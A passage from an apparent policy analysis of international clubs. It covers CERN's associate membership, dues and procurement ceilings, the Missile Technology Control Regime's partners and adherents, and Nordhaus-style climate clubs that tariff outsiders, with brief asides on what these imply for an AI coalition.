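Ireland pays €1.9 million a year as an associate member, far less than full membership would have cost. In June 2022 the responsible minister put full dues at about €14.6 million a year, plus a joining payment of 1.25 times that amount, or about €18.2 million (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2022). The associate minimum, 10 per cent of full dues, was then €1.46 million. Full dues have probably risen since, so Ireland is likely paying little more than the minimum. James Lawless, the minister who signed the agreement, told The Journal that Ireland would reassess after five years and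 might then become a full member.

### How Slovenia became a member, and Cyprus did not

Slovenia aimed for full membership from the start. It signed its agreement in December 2016 and entered the pre-stage to membership on 4 July 2017. A state must spend at least two years in the pre-stage before the Council sends a second task force to check that it has met its obligations and still satisfies the criteria. Every member must then agree to admit it, according to the voting rule on the CERN Council's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Estonia* (2024).

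Experts visited Slovenia in early 2024, and by October the Council had accepted their favourable findings. According to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in June* (2025), Slovenia deposited its accession papers on 22 May 2025. It became the 25th member on 21 June.

Slovenia pays about CHF 3.5 million a year as a full member, according to STA's *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in second half of 2025*. As an associate, it paid 70 per cent of full dues, or roughly CHF 2.5 million on the same scale. To join fully, it also owed a one-off CHF 4.4 million for a share in the infrastructure, about 1.26 times its annual dues and close to the ratio the Irish minister gave. This payment keeps latecomers from getting a free share of machines that earlier members built.

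Slovenia spent almost eight years in the pre-stage to membership, which normally lasts five at most. It had expected to become a member in July 2024, and STA attributes the delay partly to CERN's own procedures. By then Slovenia was paying most of a member's dues but still had no vote. The limit on an associate's contracts rises with its payments, but it cannot vote until it becomes a member. CERN could fix this by giving an associate its vote after five years in the pre-stage unless the task force had found a specific failing. Members would lose a veto over these states, but they would already have had five years to observe them.

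Estonia moved faster. It entered the pre-stage in February 2021, and the Council voted to admit it in March 2024. But Estonia had first written to CERN about membership in February 2018, just over six years before the vote.

Cyprus applied for membership in 2009 and entered the pre-stage in April 2016. The second task force visited in March 2022 and reported in June 2023. Cyprus had kept its obligations and met most of the criteria, but its community of physicists was too small and needed more funding, according to the CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). CERN had only 14 users (its term for visiting scientists) from Cypriot institutes at the end of that year.

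In October 2023 the Council decided that a state could move from the pre-stage to regular associate status if it agreed and had good reasons. The timing suggests members had Cyprus in mind. Cyprus asked for the change in March 2024, and the Council approved it. The Cypriot parliament ratified the new terms by 48 votes to none on 9 July 2026, according to Cyprus News Agency.

The trial gave the members information that an entrance fee could not have provided. Cyprus could pay and complied with the rules, but its physics had not grown enough to justify full membership. Cyprus learned why it had fallen short, and it can still apply to re-enter the pre-stage. An OECD candidate that fails the final vote has no comparable fallback.

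### Contracts and the ceiling

CERN buys magnets, electronics, building work and much else, and governments want their own firms to get a fair share. CERN measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = state's share of CERN's purchases ÷ state's share of contributions to CERN's budget

The coefficient uses figures for the previous four calendar years and leaves out some spending, such as utilities and orders under CHF 2,000, according to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. A coefficient of 1 means that the share of purchases won by a state's firms equals the share of the budget the state pays. CERN calls a state well balanced at 1 or above and poorly balanced below that. Long-term services on CERN's site have a separate coefficient with a threshold of 0.4.

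Associates also face a ceiling on the total value of their contracts. Tsesmelis says the ceiling takes account of the associate's share of the budget. The Irish minister told parliament in 2022 that CERN would cap Ireland's return at the amount Ireland paid.

Suppose CERN has a budget of CHF 1,200 million, and CHF 300 million of its purchases count towards the coefficient. A country would owe CHF 24 million a year as a member, or CHF 2.4 million as a regular associate at the 10 per cent floor. The amounts are illustrative, and the ceiling follows the Irish minister's description.

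| | As a member | As a regular associate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual dues | CHF 24 million | CHF 2.4 million |
| Share of the budget | 2% | 0.2% |
| Contracts won so far this year | CHF 4.5 million | CHF 1.5 million |
| Share of purchases | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Return coefficient | 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Room left under the ceiling | No ceiling | CHF 0.9 million |

The associate has done well relative to its dues, but its firms now can't take a CHF 1.2 million order, even with the lowest bid. They could if the country were a full member.

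Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine reached this limit in 2025. For 2026, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists five of the eleven associates as having reached it. Ukraine's return for 2020–23 was only 0.27, the lowest published for any country in CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*. Associates' dues are so low that a few orders can take a country from too little business to its limit.

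CERN also tries to help states that win few contracts relative to their contributions. It can limit a tender to goods and services from the twelve countries with the lowest coefficients, though an associate comes off that list once it reaches its ceiling. In 2023 CERN restricted only 8 of 133 smaller tenders in this way. Most states still win less than their share. CERN classes 24 of its 36 members and associates as poorly balanced on supply contracts for 2026–27, while its host countries, France and Switzerland, are well balanced.

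If an associate can't win more in contracts than it pays in dues, contracts alone are a poor reason to join. A firm with CHF 2 million of orders keeps only part of that as profit, while the government has paid the full CHF 2 million in dues. Membership makes more sense for Ireland if its engineers and students learn things at CERN that they could not learn at home, or if its firms use CERN work to win other customers. Irish ministers emphasized both benefits, but Ireland joined too recently for anyone to measure either.

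### A discount for large economies

The minimum payment is a much larger share of full dues for small states than for large ones. A regular associate pays at least 10 per cent of what it would owe as a member or CHF 1 million, whichever is greater. Estonia's joining payment of CHF 2.44 million implies full dues of about CHF 1.95 million, so as a regular associate under the 2017 terms it would have paid at least half of full dues. The minimum would have been about 29 per cent for Slovenia and 10 per cent for Ireland.

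A small state therefore saves relatively little by remaining an associate, and Estonia and Slovenia later became full members. Large economies have much more reason to remain associates. Brazil joined in March 2024 with a contribution of CHF 10.3 million (CERN, 2024). Under the 10 per cent rule, its full dues could be as high as CHF 103 million. Brazil would have to value a vote and unlimited bidding very highly to pay the difference.

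Members that pay in full may still gain from this arrangement, even though it looks unfair to them. Brazil would probably have paid no dues otherwise, and its CHF 10.3 million helps to fund machines that CERN would run anyway. In Buchanan's terms, one more household is sharing the cost of the pool without crowding it much. The danger is that a full member might become an associate to save up to 90 per cent of its dues. It would lose its vote, its say over new machines and its unlimited access to contracts, so the arrangement will last only if members value those rights highly.

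### A laboratory with little to hide

CERN can be generous with partial rights because it has few secrets. Its founding treaty, the *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953), keeps it out of military work and commits it to making its scientific results generally available, so a physicist in a country that pays nothing can read the same papers as one in Germany.

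Non-members can also take part in the experiments. Their universities and funding agencies sign agreements with CERN that specify what money or equipment they will contribute. Of CERN's 12,370 users at the end of 2023, about 35 per cent came from institutes in countries that were neither members nor associates, according to Tsesmelis (2024), in *CERN International Relations Update*. The United States had 2,007 users, more than any member, while Ireland had four. China, which had only a cooperation agreement, had 414, and India, an associate, had 145.

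The benefits CERN can withhold are votes, staff jobs and contracts, and it can grant jobs and contracts in part. A state that pays a tenth of the full dues can have a small allowance of contracts. Secrets are much harder to divide, because a state that has seen a tenth of a design may be able to work out much of the rest. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have this problem if it had to keep its most capable systems secret.

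CERN is therefore a better model for sharing costs than for protecting sensitive knowledge. It does fairly well on contestability because its criteria are public, associates join on standard terms, and Cyprus received specific reasons for the decision that disappointed it. But the Council makes the final decision, and a single member can block a full accession even after two task forces have supported it.

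### The break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN when it invaded Ukraine. The Council suspended that status on 8 March 2022, twelve days into the war. On 25 March it also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow.

Russia lost its place at open Council sessions when it was suspended, but scientific cooperation continued under separate agreements. At the end of 2023 CERN still had 779 users from Russian institutes, about 6 per cent of the total. CERN's spokesman later announced that it would stop working with about 500 specialists linked to Russia from 30 November 2024, almost 33 months after the suspension, according to RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politicised and unacceptable.

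CERN aimed the break at Russian state institutions and the researchers affiliated with them, not at, say, a Russian physicist employed by a German university. It also treated JINR less severely than Russia. In September 2026, CERN still listed JINR's observer status as suspended, while Russia no longer appeared on the list of observers.

The slow exit gave the experiments time to replace people, and it carried little security risk because CERN was going to publish the results anyway. A coalition with secrets could not let a hostile partner's staff stay for another two and a half years, and it could not make them forget what they had already learned. Some of CERN's former partners have taken their skills to Russian laboratories. Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told RIA Novosti in February 2026 that many had returned and that a programme to employ others would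 begin that year. He expects them to help with Russia's large facilities, which include a collider in Dubna. He has an interest in presenting their return as a gain, but experienced physicists are useful to a country building accelerators.

In September 2026, Russia still had a role in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, despite European sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, argues in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере и можно ли это остановить* (2026) that CERN's example proves the main obstacle to removing Russia is a lack of political will rather than the law. But CERN's task was easier because it was parting with an observer that had no vote, whereas Russia is a full participant in ITER and supplies parts of its magnets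 and vacuum vessel. To remove Russia, the other participants would also have to find someone else to make those parts.

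## The Missile Technology Control Regime: adopting the rules without joining

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of 35 states that coordinate their controls on missile exports. It offers outsiders a status that requires nobody's approval, unlike associate membership of CERN, which requires the Council's. A state needs the consent of all 35 to become a partner, as the regime calls its members. But any state may declare that it will follow the partners' export rules, and they will then list it as an adherent. The partners set up this procedure for unilateral adherence in 2014, and twelve years later their list had four states on it.

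### What the partners control and what they keep to themselves

The G7 countries announced the regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the partners later extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. It is a political understanding, not a treaty, so it creates no legal obligations. It has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry acts as the point of contact and passes documents between the partners.

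The partners publish guidelines on how governments should decide on exports and an annex listing the items they should control. Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their major subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), the founders took 500 kilograms as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres as the minimum distance for a strategic strike. Partners start from a "strong presumption" against exporting Category I items and license them only rarely. They may never export the factories. Category II covers less sensitive items, many of which have civilian uses, and governments have more latitude in licensing them.

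Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no partner can veto another's exports. But partners notify one another when they refuse a licence, and they should consult before selling something that another partner has refused to sell. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one partner to buy from another.

Anyone can read and copy these rules, but only partners can decide on them, admit new members and attend the regime's intelligence briefings. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, a study by Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes meetings where partners brief one another on foreign missile programmes, sometimes with highly classified intelligence. It is less clear whether partners get easier access to technology. The MTCR maintains that membership does not entitle a partner to buy anything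 from another, and the guidelines treat partners and other buyers alike. But Brockmann and colleagues note that many governments consider a buyer's membership when deciding on a licence, and that Indian policymakers seem to have expected better access from joining.

### An application and a letter

A prospective partner applies through the French point of contact. Each partner assesses the application for itself and states its position at the plenary, the regime's confidential annual meeting. A prospective adherent writes to the same office to say that it has set up controls consistent with the guidelines and annex. It also makes a political commitment to control every item on the annex, including any the partners add later.

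| | Membership | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All 35 partners, by consensus | The state itself |
| Criteria | Four loose considerations, plus whatever each partner adds | Controls that match the guidelines and annex |
| Later changes to the rules | Takes part in the decision and can block it | Commits in advance to adopt them, but may suggest changes to the annex |
| Intelligence and notices of refused licences | Yes | No |
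| Briefings on changes to the annex | Takes part in drafting the changes | Occasional |

According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, partners tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment is lasting, whether its export controls have a legal basis and follow the guidelines, and whether it enforces them. Each partner can also add its own conditions. The United States, for example, expects new partners other than the recognised nuclear powers to give up ballistic missiles in the Category I range. It has made exceptions, such as letting Ukraine keep its Scud missiles in 1998. The partners use a collection of their past decisions as their rules of procedure, but they don't publish it, so an applicant can't look up how they treated earlier cases.

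Still, according to the Arms Control Association, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of admission. This sacrifice made their applications a costly signal of the kind Koremenos and colleagues describe.

Adherence has criteria as public and entry as secure as any procedure can offer, because the rules are online and nobody can turn an adherent away. Its main weakness as a contestable arrangement is that adherents must accept future rules without voting on them. An OECD candidate also has to follow standards it didn't choose, but it can expect a vote once it joins.

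### Who blocked whom

The regime had 32 partners by the end of 1998. South Korea joined in 2001 and Bulgaria in 2004. Over the next 22 years, the partners admitted only India.

China applied in 2004. The United States was among the partners that opposed the application, citing weaknesses in China's controls on missile exports. The Arms Control Association reports that the partners rejected China because Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. But NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a page by a Washington nuclear security non-profit, describes the application as still under review. Both accounts may be accurate, since an application without consensus can stay on the agenda indefinitely. This objection concerned China's export controls, which are the subject of the regime's published considerations for membership.

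Other vetoes are harder to defend on those terms. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for many years. Russia has refused every applicant from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria's admission, according to Brockmann and colleagues, who count at least nine EU members among the applicants. Eighteen of the EU's 27 members are partners, so the veto seems to have kept out the rest. Russia argued in 2008 that the regime should open up to countries with significant missile technology, and it supported China and Kazakhstan. That argument has some merit, because restraint matters most in states that have missiles to sell, but it doesn't explain why small states with good export controls must stay out.

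Italy blocked India's admission in October 2015. India joined the following June, after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy. India's export controls can hardly have improved enough in eight months to explain the change. Nine other countries applied in 2015, and the partners admitted none of them.

When India joined, it gained a veto over the admission of China, which was then helping to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar body for nuclear exports. Other partners gained the same advantage by joining before other applicants. Russia joined in 1995 and Türkiye in 1997, and both have since vetoed later applicants. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus, which could have blocked Türkiye if it had joined first.

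The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* proposes admitting states by set criteria and replacing consensus with a majority or two-thirds vote on some questions. With 35 partners, a two-thirds rule would require 24 votes, so keeping a state out would take 12 partners instead of one. However, the partners would need consensus to adopt the new rule, so Russia and Türkiye would have to agree to give up the veto they have been using. Russia has had even less reason to do so since it invaded Ukraine, another partner, in 2022.

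### What adherents receive

Adherents can attend technical outreach meetings, where partners explain recent changes to the annex. There they can present their own export policies and suggest changes to the annex. They can also meet the regime's chair, and partners may agree to share some presentations by their licensing and enforcement experts. Adherents do not get a vote, the partners' intelligence, or access to the database where partners record refused licences. They also lack access to the enforcement handbook, which includes contacts customs officers can call at any hour.

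Adherents don't have even this modest package to themselves, since applicants and interested states can also attend the outreach meetings. The partners held these meetings in 2009, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the MTCR mentions none since. The regime's chairs also visit non-partners to discuss export controls. Brockmann and colleagues list 26 such visits between 2012 and 2022. Only one, to Kazakhstan in 2021, was to a state that had already formally adhered, while Pakistan, which has not adhered, received five. Spending time on states that have yet to adopt the rules makes sense, but it offers little to those that have already adopted them.

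An adherent to the MTCR takes on the same export rules as a partner but gets few of a partner's rights. CERN's associate members have much better terms, because they pay reduced dues for their partial rights.

### How American sanctions law treats adherents

American law gives adherents a more valuable benefit, but it defines "adherent" differently. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the president must punish a foreign company that knowingly trades in annex items in a way that helps a country that is not an "MTCR adherent" acquire or build missiles. If the items are in Category II, the company loses its missile-related US government contracts and its licences to receive American missile technology for two years. If they are in Category I, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for American military goods for at least two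 years. If the trade contributed substantially to a missile programme, the president must usually ban imports of the company's products as well. The president can waive these penalties if doing so is essential to national security.

The law exempts sales to end users in an adherent country and trade that an adherent's laws authorise. It also exempts a company that an adherent is already prosecuting or has cleared, provided the United States is satisfied with how the adherent handled the case.

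The U.S. Code defines an adherent in *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* and the provisions that follow it. A country qualifies if it participates in the regime, or if it controls the same items under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. A letter to the French foreign ministry is not obviously such an understanding, so on a plain reading a state can be on the regime's list of adherents without being an adherent under American law.

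A company that knowingly sells Category II propellant ingredients to a foreign missile programme faces two years of US sanctions if neither its own country nor the buyer's has any connection with the regime. The company is exempt if its country is a partner and licensed the sale, or if the buyer's country is a partner. If the company's country is only on the regime's list, the company faces the same sanctions unless that country also has an understanding with Washington.

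Congress narrowed this exemption in 1999. Under any understanding reached after 1 January 2000, a country must either promise not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries or accept that the United States may still sanction such exports. A country that accepts this possibility gets little from the exemption when its companies sell to those programmes. The president must also send Congress the text of the understanding and an assessment of the country's record, and the intelligence services must report any evidence that the country took part in such trade during the previous two years.

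The exemption is a club good that could make adherence worthwhile for a state with an aerospace industry. But the state has to negotiate it with the United States, which may refuse even if the state meets the regime's published conditions.

### Why so few states have adhered

Estonia and Latvia adhered within about a year of the procedure's creation. Kazakhstan followed in October 2017 according to NTI, though Brockmann and colleagues date its declaration to 2018/19. In their anniversary message of October 2022, the partners named only these three. The regime's own list now includes Cyprus, and NTI also counts four adherents. Cyprus must have adhered after that message, but the MTCR's *News* page, which has nothing later than 2023, has no announcement of it.

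Four adherents is a poor result for a status open to more than 150 states, but the rules have spread further, and outsiders evidently find them more useful than the status. Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia declared before 2014 that they would follow the guidelines but never sent the formal notice. A growing number of other countries use versions of the EU's control list, which incorporates the annex. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain export controls, and the annex gives governments a ready-made list.

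Brockmann and colleagues offer several explanations, including that states may see adherence as second-class membership and worry that adherents will never become partners. The worry is reasonable, because a state that already follows all the rules has less to offer in exchange for a seat. The pattern of adherence partly supports this explanation. All four adherents appear to have sought membership and been vetoed, so they had little to lose by accepting a lower status. India, which had better prospects, said in 2008 that it would follow the guidelines but never used the formal procedure before joining. However, these are only five cases, and the explanation works less well for the six other EU members outside the regime, which face the same Russian veto as Estonia and Latvia but have not adhered.

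Those six states are better evidence for another of the study's explanations, that the benefits are few and irregular. EU law already requires them to control the items on the annex, so formal adherence would take little more than a letter, and those that haven't sent one probably expect to gain almost nothing from it. Brockmann and colleagues also found, while helping to train officials from non-partner states, that many didn't know what adherence offered. That may well be true of countries with little contact with the regime, but it is less convincing for Romania and Slovakia, which work with partners in the EU every day and had already pledged to follow the guidelines.

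The lack of benefits therefore seems to matter more than the stigma. If adherents received something useful every year, some states would probably put up with second-class status, as CERN's associates do.

### China's pledge and the missing inspectors

The regime has no procedure for checking whether partners or adherents comply. When a question comes up, governments discuss it with one another, which sometimes produces a clearer rule. After Britain and France sold a cruise missile called the Black Shaheen, the partners agreed in 2002 on a standard way to calculate a cruise missile's range, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But partners don't always do even easy tasks. The US Government Accountability Office found in the same year that 65 per cent of them were not reporting refused licences on time.

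China shows how hard it is to judge compliance from outside. It agreed to follow the guidelines in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), but did not publish a full list of controlled missile items until 2002. The Arms Control Association credits China with ending sales of complete missile systems and tightening its controls, but press reports and independent experts name it as an exporter of Category I drones. China has also never sent the formal notice that would commit it to every later change in the annex.

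Even a confirmed drone sale would not prove that China had broken its promise. The guidelines allow Category I exports on rare occasions and leave the decision to the exporting government, and the United States has sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. An inspector who counted every drone would still have to judge whether the sales were rare enough to be allowed.

In August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States. Its commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation obligations, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The United States has had nuclear missiles for decades, so it is hard to see what proliferation the controls could prevent. A government that judges its own compliance can present almost any export restriction as responsible.

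### How the United States reread the rules on drones

Large American drones such as the Reaper fall into Category I. American manufacturers complained that the rules were costing them sales to competitors outside the regime, particularly in China. In 2017 the United States raised the matter with the other partners, and in March 2018 it formally proposed treating drones below a certain speed as Category II. It revised the proposal several times, but the partners never reached consensus, mainly because Russia objected.

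The United States then went ahead alone, announcing in July 2020 that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the regime doesn't cover. Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones that spring, according to a Reuters story carried by Reporter.gr.

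Supporters of the change have a reasonable case. Armies and companies use these drones mostly for surveillance and other work unrelated to nuclear weapons, and two RAND studies played down the risk that buyers would turn them into cruise missiles. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that the change could make it easier to justify relaxing the rules on conventionally armed missiles, because armies increasingly use those in ordinary warfare too. The United States has not entirely abandoned the threshold. A Commerce Department rule of August 2026 eased controls on many drones but kept them for any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*.

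The way the United States adopted the new policy weakens the case for adherence, whatever the policy's merits. The consensus veto prevented the partners from changing the text of the guidelines, but it couldn't stop one of them from applying the text differently. Some members of Congress objected, while other governments said little in public. Estonia and the other adherents have promised to follow guidelines on which they have no vote, and they can see a founder of the regime following its own version of them.

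### What open entry allows the partners to share

Any state can become an adherent by writing a letter, so the partners can safely give adherents only what they would give to everyone. A government secretly helping a foreign missile programme could adhere as easily as Estonia did. If adherents received intelligence about smuggling networks, that government would have a good reason to become one.

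The partners could still offer adherents more. Brockmann and colleagues recommend annual outreach meetings and wider access to the partners' guidance on enforcing export controls, neither of which would reveal much to a smuggler. More sensitive benefits would require some assurance that an adherent keeps its promises. Inspections could provide that assurance, as they might in a coalition that verifies limits on AI, but the MTCR's partners have never agreed to inspect even one another.

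## Climate clubs that put tariffs on outsiders

Any state can adopt the MTCR's rules by sending a letter, but it gets little in return. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a coalition that is just as open but gives outsiders a much stronger reason to join. Members would price carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed level and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. Any state could escape the tariff by adopting the carbon price. The paper presents this club as an idealised blueprint, and the club that governments later founded around the G7 has no such tariff.

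The club needs the tariff because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. In a simple model, Nordhaus shows that a government acting alone will set a carbon price equal to the worldwide harm from a ton of emissions multiplied by its country's share of world output. If a ton does $25 of harm and the country produces a tenth of world output, it will charge $2.50 a ton. He estimates that carbon prices set this way would average about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

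Voluntary agreements barely improve on this. When all countries in the model are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. Each new member raises the price that is best for the group, moving it further from the price each member would choose alone and making it more tempting to leave.

Nordhaus therefore uses access to members' markets as the club good. It suits an open club because sharing it with new members doesn't leave less for existing ones. Each state that joins adds its market to those closed to outsiders, so membership becomes more valuable as the club grows.

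### A flat tariff on all imports

Suppose the members agree on a carbon price of $25 a ton. Each can reach it with a carbon tax, a cap-and-trade scheme (in which firms trade a limited number of emission permits), or both. The members then charge the same tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the exporter made the goods.

Most earlier proposals would have taxed each import according to the carbon emitted in making it, as the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism now does for some goods. Nordhaus considers such taxes complicated and too narrow. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a tax on its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A flat tariff penalises a country for failing to control its total emissions. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour,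 2025) also finds little promise in carbon border taxes. In its model of world trade, adding the best-designed border taxes to each country's own carbon tax reduced global emissions by only another 1.3 per cent.

### When a state gains by joining

A self-interested state joins the club when

added cost of cutting emissions < tariff loss avoided + climate benefit to the state itself

or A < T + B for short. Consider a state that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage and exports $200 billion of goods a year. To reach a price of $25, it must cut another 400 million tons. The easiest cuts cost almost nothing and the hardest cost $25 a ton, so the average is about $12.50 and A is $5 billion. If a ton does $25 of harm worldwide, the state saves itself $2.50 for each ton it cuts, so B is $1 billion. For simplicity, assume that the tariff costs the state the tariff rate multiplied by its sales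 to members. All the figures are illustrative.

| Carbon price and harm per ton | Tariff | Share of exports sold to members | A ($ billion) | T ($ billion) | B ($ billion) | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 3% | Half | 5 | 3 | 1 | No |
| $25 | 3% | Three quarters | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | Yes |
| $50 | 3% | All | 20 | 6 | 4 | No |
| $50 | 9% | All | 20 | 18 | 4 | Yes |

The state stays out while members buy half its exports and joins once they buy three quarters. A club can therefore grow in stages, because each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. Doubling the carbon price makes the state less likely to join, because it must then cut twice as much at twice the average cost, while its tariff loss does not increase.

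Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a climate club with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent on outsiders, if all other high-income countries had already joined. Joining would add $11.6 billion a year to US spending on cutting emissions and reduce US climate damage by $3.4 billion, a net loss of $8.2 billion if there were no tariff. With the tariff, staying out would cost the country $15.6 billion in trade, so joining would leave it $7.4 billion better off. This figure excludes the $36.7 billion it would gain as a member from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, since tariffs push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. That gain disappears once every country has joined.

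### How many regions join

To see which clubs would be stable, Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. In each case, 44 in all, he assumed that the carbon price equalled the worldwide harm from emitting a ton. He counted a club as stable if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together.

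| Carbon price | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | No stable club; about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable club; about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

At $12.50, most or all regions joined even at very low tariffs. With no tariff, a group that started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol fell apart in every run of the model.

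At a target carbon price of $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A country that would charge $2.50 on its own has to raise its price by $22.50 to enter a $25 club, but one that would charge $10 has to raise it by $90 to enter a $100 club. Emissions cuts get more expensive as a country makes more of them, so the cost of joining rises faster than the carbon price. When the club has few members, its tariff also covers only a small part of an outsider's exports. At medium tariff rates, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target.

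This limitation is serious because full membership would cut emissions by only 18 per cent at a carbon price of $25 a ton, and by 36 per cent at $50. Nordhaus used a central estimate of about $24 for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use $156, based on later figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the higher figure is right, the carbon prices at which small tariffs work are far below the efficient price.

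### Clubs that grow from a few members

The simulation shows which clubs would be stable, but Nordhaus admits that he has no clear answer to how one would get started. Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz, Håkon Sælen and Arild Underdal studied this question with an agent-based model, in which each country follows simple decision rules and reacts to what the others do. The founders are enthusiasts, willing to do more than their narrow self-interest requires. Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024), in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*, explain that members in this model must spend 1 per cent of GDP a year on cutting emissions. A reluctant country joins if the benefits exceed this cost. Its entry changes the calculation for the others, who decide again until no country wants to change its decision.

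In the simulations, a club could start with fewer than five major members and eventually have a large effect on global emissions. It did best when the United States and the European Union founded it together, and in many runs those two could then attract China. Growth also depended on large incentives and on members avoiding disputes over other issues. Benefits reserved for members worked well with conditional commitments, which are promises to cut emissions more if a particular country joins. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* used a similar model to compare the United States as a leader, a follower and a permanent outsider, and found that a lack of American leadership significantly limited what clubs could achieve.

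Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also study trade penalties, using a more detailed model of 19 economies and 18 industries. In the model, a core group moves first. Its members trade freely with each other and set the taxes on trade with outsiders that benefit members most. The other countries then decide whether to join. For each core group, the researchers looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would end up a member.

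| Core members | Highest carbon price with everyone in | Cut in global emissions | Share of the cut under ideal carbon pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

When the EU and the United States form the core, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Türkiye are among the first to join, mostly because they trade heavily with the founders. China joins in the fifth round, and India and Australia in the sixth. The penalties are much heavier than those Nordhaus tried. In this model, the trade taxes that suit a country best are typically equivalent to a tariff of about 17 per cent. Nordhaus stopped at 10 per cent because higher rates would seriously burden trade.

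Both lines of research suggest that a club's prospects depend heavily on who founds it, so open admission alone is not enough to make it grow. The EU could start alone, but in the model this would support a carbon price of only $36. China makes the largest difference as a founder, but it would have to accept a price of $89 from the start to press others to do the same.

### Would outsiders retaliate?

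Nordhaus assumes that outsiders won't retaliate with tariffs of their own, and proposes that the treaty forbid it. This assumption helps his case, but a large economy facing a new tariff would probably retaliate. In his example of the United States, joining is still worth $7.4 billion a year without any gain from taxing outsiders. But if retaliation cost the United States more than this as a member, it would decide not to join.

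Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders retaliate with the trade taxes that suit them best, and every country still joins in all three of their cases. This is a good reply to the objection about tariffs, but governments can also retaliate in other ways, such as stopping exports of a mineral that members need. They may also resist a threat even when giving in would do less economic harm, because voters resent foreign pressure. Neither model includes such motives. Although nobody pays a penalty once every country has joined, the founders have to impose penalties and endure retaliation until then.

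### The conflict with trade law

WTO members have promised, with some exceptions, to charge the same tariffs on all members' goods. Nordhaus concedes that his tariff would appear to conflict with existing law. It penalises goods because of how a country produces things, and it is as high for a country that narrowly misses the carbon price as for one that does nothing. He advises against stretching an obscure exception to cover it and proposes "climate amendments" to trade law that would permit the tariff and ban retaliation. Requiring an amendment would also emphasise that climate change is an unusually grave threat and that governments shouldn't use such tariffs for every worthy cause.

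Under the WTO's founding agreement, an amendment to the basic rule of equal treatment takes effect only when every member accepts it. States that expected to pay the club's tariff could therefore block the amendment that would give the tariff its legal basis, even though no single member of the club can veto the admission of a new one.

*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that could begin immediately under existing WTO law. If this legal claim holds up, the law would not need to be amended. No government has yet founded a club with tariffs of this kind, so no WTO panel has ruled on whether they are legal. Nordhaus himself warns that governments should link trade to climate policy only if the benefits justify the danger, because open trade has greatly raised living standards.

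### Fairness to poor states

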